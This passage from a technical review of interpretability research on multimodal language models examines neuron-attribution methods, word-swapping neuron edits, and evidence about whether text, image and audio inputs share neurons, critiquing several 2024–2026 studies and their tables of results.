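The top neurons by contribution score are mostly in the higher layers of all three models, whereas those that Schwettmann and colleagues found in GPT-J were mostly in early layers. The two methods measure different stages. Their attribution score applies to image patches, where a neuron can influence the caption only if attention in a later layer copies its effect forward, and early neurons have more layers left for this to happen. The contribution score applies to the position where the word appears and counts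 only direct additions to the word's score, so it gives low scores to early neurons, which work largely by activating later ones.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, used the contribution score to find neurons for facts in text-only models, including GPT-J. These neurons, too, were mostly in the higher layers. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is a citizen of India, the top three neurons were in layers 17, 20 and 14, and their lists included "Delhi" and "Mumbai".

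Sato and Takagi (2025), in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, compared both scores in a single model with image input, MiniGPT-4. The attribution score again tended to select neurons in earlier layers, while the contribution score selected neurons mostly in the final layer. Sato and Takagi averaged both scores over the image positions, so position can't fully explain the difference. The contribution score also counts only direct effects, which shifts its selection towards neurons near the end of the network.

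Their own method tries to select neurons that depend on the object in the picture. It first erases the object, say a bear, by filling in the background, and keeps the neurons whose activation at some image position drops by more than a threshold. It then keeps only those whose activation times gradient for the word "bear" is also high enough. Sato and Takagi tested the three methods on 90 COCO photographs of 30 kinds of object by adding noise to the chosen neurons at the image positions:

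| Method | Target object missing from caption | Other objects still named |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage filtering | 77% | 70% |
| Attribution score | 75% | 37% |
| Contribution score | 37% | 74% |

Editing the filtered neurons removed the target about as often as editing those chosen by the attribution score and did much less damage to other captions, which is encouraging. The comparison with the contribution score is unfair, because noise at image positions in the final layer can't affect the caption. Sato and Takagi also set the thresholds by hand for each photograph and used only one model, so it is unclear how well the method would work elsewhere.

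### Swapping one word for another

Pan and colleagues also intervened on the neurons they had found, first by adding random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. LLaVA had described one picture as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. Adding noise to the neurons for "sky" removed the sky from the caption, but adding it to those for "branches" made LLaVA produce only gibberish. Adding noise to five random neurons did not change the caption. As in the GPT-J ablations, this is a weak control, because most neurons have little influence on any caption.

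They then replaced the noise with a calculated change meant to turn one word into another. To change "cat" to "monkey", the algorithm takes the top neurons for "cat", usually five, and records each one's activation o on the photograph. It then adjusts the neuron's output weights from v to v′ by gradient descent, in 1,000 small steps, to reduce this loss:

loss = o × (v′ · u_cat − v′ · u_monkey) + β × ‖v′ − v‖

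The vectors u_cat and u_monkey are the two words' rows in the unembedding matrix. The first part of the loss falls as the neuron's output raises the score of "monkey" relative to "cat". The second part is the size of the change, weighted by the constant β, which is set to 4. The calculation uses only the recorded activation and the weights, so it doesn't require running the model again or retraining it.

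The first part shifts the output weights in a single direction, from "cat" towards "monkey". The edited neuron fires on the same inputs as before, but its output now makes "monkey" more likely and "cat" less likely. This could work with any neuron that is active when the model is about to write "cat", even if it has no special connection to cats.

All three models had described a white cat sleeping in or on a tree. After the edit, they described a white monkey there instead. Changing "cat" to "clock" had less natural results. InstructBLIP kept the rest of the cat's description and wrote "a white clock sleeping in a tree", while LLaVA described a clock sitting on a tree stump.

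Pan and colleagues changed "bird" to "cat" in LLaVA using a photograph of a bird on a beach, then tested the edit on other pictures. The edited model described a photograph of a bird in a puddle as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water", so the edit isn't tied to one picture. Its caption for a river without birds stayed the same, but this is an easy control, since LLaVA had no reason to mention a bird there. A photograph of a dog would have been a harder test, because "dog" and "cat" can share their top neuron.

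The paper gives no success rate, but its appendix lists about 60 more edits on four photographs, with mixed results. Changing "boat" to "plane" gave a plane flying in the background, but changing "dog" to "bag" gave "a white bag bag bag". The edits seem to act on pieces of words more than on concepts. Each edit swaps one token for another, and the model can continue the new token as a different word. The target "sun" became "a sunny day", "hall" became "hallway", and "ship" became "ship shipment".

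*Precise Localization of Memories* extended the method to answers of several tokens and measured how often it worked, using a different loss and text-only models. It also tested the same editing procedure on random neurons:

| Model | New answer given: chosen neurons | New answer given: random neurons | Also under another name: chosen | Also under another name: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 85.6% | 90.6% | 60.8% |
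| Llama 2 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 79.0% |

In the two Llama models, editing random neurons worked almost as well as editing the chosen ones when the test used the original question. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited neurons already held the fact. The choice of neurons mattered more when the question used another name for the subject, so the contribution score is still useful for choosing them. But Fu and colleagues found that edits made with an image can fail when the question is in text alone.

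## Tests of whether the same neurons serve text, images and sound

Schwettmann and colleagues searched for neurons only while their models were processing pictures, as did Pan and colleagues. To find out whether a neuron serves the same concept in text, researchers can run the search twice, once with each kind of input, and count the neurons found both times. Two studies from 2026 did this, and their results seem to conflict. Fu and colleagues found that text and images had almost no neurons in common in one model, while Lin and colleagues found substantial overlap between text and sound in three others.

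### Measuring cross-modal overlap

Lin and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one of them. If two lists of 100 neurons share 20, they contain 180 different neurons, so the overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. This is lower than the fraction of each list that also appears on the other, which is 20/100, or 0.20.

Two random lists of k neurons from a model with N neurons share k²/N neurons on average. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the audio models, has 530,432 neurons. Two random lists of 100 would therefore share 0.019 neurons on average, for a Jaccard overlap of about 0.0001. An overlap of 0.11 is more than a thousand times what chance would give.

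Random lists are a weak baseline, though, because neurons that have much larger activations than others, or that sit in layers a method favours, can appear on the lists for many unrelated concepts. The overlap between lists for different concepts, such as "dog" in sound and "cat" in text, is a better baseline.

### The same fact with and without a picture

To study how to edit facts in a model, Fu and colleagues adapted a set of facts so they could ask about each one in three ways. For the Angora rabbit's country of origin, for example, the text-only question names the rabbit, the image question comes with a photograph and refers to "the rabbit in the photo", and the combined question includes both the photograph and the name.

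Fu and colleagues ranked the neurons by contribution score for each version. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text-only and image questions was 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. In Qwen-VL, it was around 0.3. For LLaVA, they call the overlap "remarkably low" but don't give a number in the text.

They don't name the overlap formula either. If it is the fraction of each list that is shared, the InstructBLIP lists of 1,000 neurons have about 22 in common. If it is the Jaccard index, they have about 43. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) counts 352,256 neurons in a version of LLaVA whose language model is the same size as InstructBLIP's. Two random lists of 1,000 from that many neurons would share about three, so even this low overlap is above chance.

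A more serious gap is that Fu and colleagues don't say whether they scored the same word in all three conditions. If InstructBLIP answered differently when given the photograph, and they scored that answer, the lists would differ even if every word had the same neurons in every modality. Their Angora example suggests this may have happened. With the text-only question, the top neuron is L20.u5467, which decodes to "England", "Australia" and "Germany". With the photograph, it is L20.u9774, which decodes to "hole", "golf" and "course" and seems unlikely to contribute most to the name of a country.

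The combined question names the rabbit, as the text-only question does, but in InstructBLIP its neurons overlap by about 0.93 with those for the image question and hardly at all with those for the text-only question. The difference therefore seems to depend on whether there is a picture, not on how the question identifies the rabbit. None of the three conditions includes an unrelated photograph, which would have shown whether any picture has this effect.

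### Edits that fail without the picture

Fu and colleagues then edited facts using questions with images and checked whether the new answers also appeared in response to text-only questions. They compared several methods, including the neuron editing from *Precise Localization of Memories*, ordinary fine-tuning, and SERAC, which stores edits in a separate memory and uses a classifier to decide when a question concerns one of them. Each cell gives the rate of exactly correct new answers, first with image and text, then with text alone.

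| Model | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 86.5% / 68.3% | 99.4% / 98.2% | 99.6% / 28.1% |
| LLaVA | 97.0% / 92.7% | 100.0% / 99.7% | 99.6% / 26.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 92.3% / 79.8% | 98.8% / 98.2% | 99.8% / 27.8% |

Neuron editing loses 18 percentage points in InstructBLIP, 12 in Qwen-VL and 4 in LLaVA. Fine-tuning loses almost nothing, although it disturbs answers to unrelated questions even more than neuron editing does. SERAC fails most often, but it doesn't edit the model's neurons, so its failures come from the classifier.

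Fu and colleagues attribute the failures to separate sets of neurons for images and text, so an edit made with a picture changes the image neurons but not the text neurons. If this is right, models with less overlap between the two sets should lose more. But LLaVA, with its "remarkably low" overlap, loses less than Qwen-VL, with an overlap of about 0.3.

The paper's own editing method, DECODE, provides another test. It edits the image neurons using the image question and the text neurons using the text-only question, one set after the other. The finished edits work on text alone in 93–96% of cases, which is unsurprising because DECODE trains on a text-only question. But after DECODE had edited only the image neurons in InstructBLIP, the model already gave the new answer to 86.7% of text-only questions and 84.0% of questions with image and text. In LLaVA, the same step reached 63.9% and 88.5%.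 Low overlap evidently doesn't have to stop an edit to the image neurons from carrying over to text, since the edits carried over completely in InstructBLIP, where the overlap was 0.018.

### Hearing a label and reading it

Lin and colleagues studied the audio-language models Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They used recordings with 24 labels, covering nine animals, five emotions, eight spoken languages and two genders. For each label they also wrote five short descriptions, such as "This is an angry voice."

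They ran the recordings and the descriptions separately and averaged each neuron's activation over the positions of the sound or the text. Some neurons are highly active whatever the input, so they ranked neurons by distinctiveness instead of activation:

distinctiveness for "angry" = average activation for "angry" − average activation for the other emotions

Suppose one neuron's activation averages 5.0 for "angry" and 4.9 for the other emotions, while another's averages 0.9 and 0.2. The first is far more active, but its distinctiveness is only 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the second.

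Lin and colleagues used a fifth of the data to choose the list length, 100 or 200 neurons, that gave the most overlap, and measured the overlap on the rest. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap for matching labels ("angry" in sound and text), then for mismatched labels ("angry" in sound and "happy" in text).

| Labels | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | DeSTA2.5-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.245 / 0.093 | 0.264 / 0.100 | 0.094 / 0.075 |
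| Emotions | 0.174 / 0.113 | 0.202 / 0.115 | 0.121 / 0.074 |
| Languages | 0.177 / 0.089 | 0.216 / 0.090 | 0.125 / 0.087 |
| Gender | 0.144 / 0.070 | 0.098 / 0.072 | 0.127 / 0.046 |

Matching labels share more neurons in every case. To test whether this was due to chance, Lin and colleagues tried every possible pairing of the sound labels with the text labels. The result for the correct pairing was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and label group that they could test. They could not test gender because its two labels allow only two pairings, which is too few.

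The mismatched overlaps are also hundreds of times higher than chance. For emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, they are about two-thirds as high as the matched ones. Neurons whose activations vary a lot may rank highly for almost any label, so the evidence for shared concepts is the gap between matched and mismatched overlap. That gap is much smaller than the one between matched overlap and chance.

The descriptions contain the label, so the text neurons might respond only to that word. Lin and colleagues checked this for emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni by replacing the labels with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry". The new sets of shared neurons overlapped with the original ones by about 0.52, while sets for different emotions overlapped by 0.05 or less. The neurons are therefore not tied to a single word, at least in this case.

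### Steering and switching off the shared neurons

In the steering test, Lin and colleagues took the difference between a neuron's average activations on text with two different labels, such as "happy" and "sad". They added a multiple of this difference to each shared "happy" neuron while the model processed a sad recording, and counted how often the model answered "happy". They also tested silent inputs, 20% of which Qwen2.5-Omni labelled as happy without steering. Steering the shared neurons raised this to 100%, while steering the best of five random sets of neurons raised it to 45%.

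They also switched off growing sets of shared neurons for a whole group of labels, such as all five emotions, and counted how many it took to reduce accuracy by more than 10% on that task and on the other three tasks. In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotion recognition fell by that much after 1,618 neurons were switched off, and on the other tasks only after 71,812.

| Model | Labels where steering beat random neurons | Tasks that declined before the others |
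|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 | 4 of 4 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 | 2 of 4 |

The ablation results held up well when Lin and colleagues resampled the test questions, except for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, where performance on the task declined first in only 39% of resamples. The sets of neurons that mattered in the ablations ranged from 317 to more than 74,000, compared with the lists of 100 or 200 in the overlap test.

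Neither intervention shows that these neurons are important because they are shared. Switching off the neurons most specific to sound did about as much damage as switching off the shared ones. The steering test did not compare the shared neurons with neurons that are distinctive only in text, which might also push the model towards the word "happy".

DeSTA2.5-Audio is the model most like GPT-J with images, because its language model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed frozen while an adapter learned to connect it to sound. The other two language models were themselves trained on sound. The weaker results in DeSTA2.5-Audio might mean that shared neurons depend on joint training, or they might arise because this model also receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech. A French transcript shows that the speaker is speaking French, regardless of any changes to the neurons that respond to sound.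 The transcripts may therefore explain why steering worked for only one of eight languages.

Transcripts don't explain the weak results for animals, because 94% of those recordings produced none. The cause could be that the language model is frozen or that it comes from a different model family. Still, in DeSTA2.5-Audio too, matching labels shared significantly more neurons than mismatched ones, and steering worked for four of the five emotions. A language model trained only on text can apparently have neurons that respond to an emotion both in a sentence and in a voice.

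### Voices and faces

For each emotion, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, selected the 0.5% of neurons that fired most selectively for it, once using recordings and once using photographs of faces. The recording and photograph sets had few neurons in common, but they usually overlapped more when both were for the same emotion than when they were for different ones.

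They then switched off the neurons they had found with one kind of input while the model processed the other kind. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion associated with those neurons.

| Model | Faces, face neurons off | Faces, voice neurons off | Voices, voice neurons off | Voices, face neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | −25.8 | −18.1 | −14.9 | −8.5 |
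| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | −10.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −10.4 | −7.2 | −11.7 | −7.3 |

Random neuron sets of the same size changed accuracy by at most about one point. The effects transfer between voices and faces, but are smaller than within one modality.

These neurons may have more to do with choosing an answer than with perceiving an emotion. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons for one emotion, accuracy on the others usually rose slightly, as it would if the model chose the first emotion less often. The neurons could represent the category the model has chosen, but they can't just promote a particular letter, because the models answered with a letter and the order of the options varied. The models were also poor at recognising emotions in voices, with 27–37% correct where guessing would give 20%.

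### How far the studies conflict

Overlap can be far above chance even when most of the neurons selected for a label in sound are not among those selected for it in text. Lin and colleagues' highest overlap, 0.264, means that two lists of 100 neurons share about 42. Their lowest, 0.094, means that they share about 17.

The remaining difference from Fu and colleagues' figures may come from how each study selects neurons. Lin and colleagues look for neurons that respond to the input, at the positions of the sound or text, while the contribution score finds neurons that promote the answer, at the last position. The questions also differ. An angry voice and the sentence "The speaker feels angry" convey the same label, but a photograph of a rabbit doesn't show its country of origin. The model has to recognise the rabbit and recall a fact about it, and failing at either step would change which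 neurons are active.

The measured overlap depends heavily on how units are selected. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a text model for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a related vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and found an overlap of 74.5%. But they selected units whose removal changed the model's output on every reasoning problem, and many of these were in attention rather than the MLP block. Switching off the shared units reduced accuracy on a visual mathematics test to zero. Such units seem to be necessary for reasoning in general, so their overlap reveals little about particular concepts.

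Xu and colleagues sorted all of LLaVA's neurons by whether they fired on image patches, words or both. They used 23,000 pictures with descriptions and examined the 50 examples that activated each neuron most. Using a cut-off of 80% of these examples, they classed 5.4% of neurons as visual, 14.2% as textual and 5.5% as multimodal, while most had no clear type. One multimodal neuron, L7.u1410, fired on pictures of aeroplanes and on words related to them, but the classification didn't require the picture and the words to match. The model received each picture together with its description. Attention can copy information from the picture to the words, so a neuron that fires on the word "plane" may be responding to the picture. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by running sound and text separately.

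### An earlier claim of cross-modal invariance

Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, list "cross-modal invariance" in their abstract among the properties of the neurons they found. They had a model describe or draw the same thing ten times and measured how many neurons were important every time, which they call "cross-sample invariance" in the main text. This does not test whether the same neurons serve text and images, although the term in the abstract suggests that it does.

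Fang and colleagues did compare modalities in the output. Their main model, GILL, can produce text and, with a separate image generator, images. For a dog, they looked for the neurons that contributed most to the word "dog" and those that contributed most to the part of the generated picture showing the dog. The two sets overlapped only partly, and they concluded that the important neurons are specific to each modality. Their result is closer to Fu and colleagues' conclusion than the abstract suggests.

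In one of their examples, L23.u5318, which decodes to "horses" and "horse", was the top neuron for both the word "horse" and the picture of a horse. In another, the word "dog" and the picture of a dog had different top neurons, L24.u10710 and L24.u12845, although both neurons decode to "dogs" and "dog".

### Whether the neuron is the right unit

Low overlap between the neurons that respond to pictures and those that respond to text doesn't rule out a shared representation of a concept. Suppose one neuron detects dogs in pictures, another detects the word "dog", and both have output weights that favour "dog". The lists of neurons for pictures and text would have none in common, but both neurons would add much the same vector to the residual stream, so later layers would receive the same information from either input.

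Lin and colleagues also compared all the neurons at once, measuring the similarity between whole sets of activations for sound and text, but this didn't solve the problem. Whether the labels matched explained less than 10% of the variation in similarity, because activity unrelated to the label dominated. Wang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, take an intermediate approach, modeling how several neurons contribute to a concept together.

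Sparse autoencoder features are another alternative to single neurons, since each feature can be spread over many neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to 34 million features from a middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They report that the features also responded to images, even though the autoencoders had learned only from text, so the autoencoders' training probably didn't create the link between modalities. But Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained only on text would have such features.

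*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* gives a rough estimate of how common multimodal features are in a version of LLaVA. For each of the first 5,000 features in one layer, the researchers collected the five examples in which image patches activated it most and the five in which words did. A larger model then described what each group had in common. If CLIP and a similar model, ALIGN, both rated the similarity of a feature's two descriptions above 0.8, the researchers labelled the feature multimodal. Otherwise, they assigned it to the modality whose description fitted its examples better.

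| Label | Features | Share of labelled features |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | 2,291 | 79% |
| Visual | 470 | 16% |
| Multimodal | 132 | 5% |

The other 2,107 features received no label. One multimodal feature responded to pictures of breakfast food and to words such as "eggs", "bacon" and "sausages".

The number of multimodal features falls from 223 to 23 when the similarity threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.9. It also depends on the pictures. Among the first 1,000 features, 19 counted as multimodal with the main dataset and 9 with COCO. The procedure may also make the two descriptions too similar, because the larger model was given the accompanying text when describing the image patches and the picture when describing the words. As in Xu and colleagues' study, LLaVA processed the pictures and text together, so some features may have fired on words because of what was in the picture.
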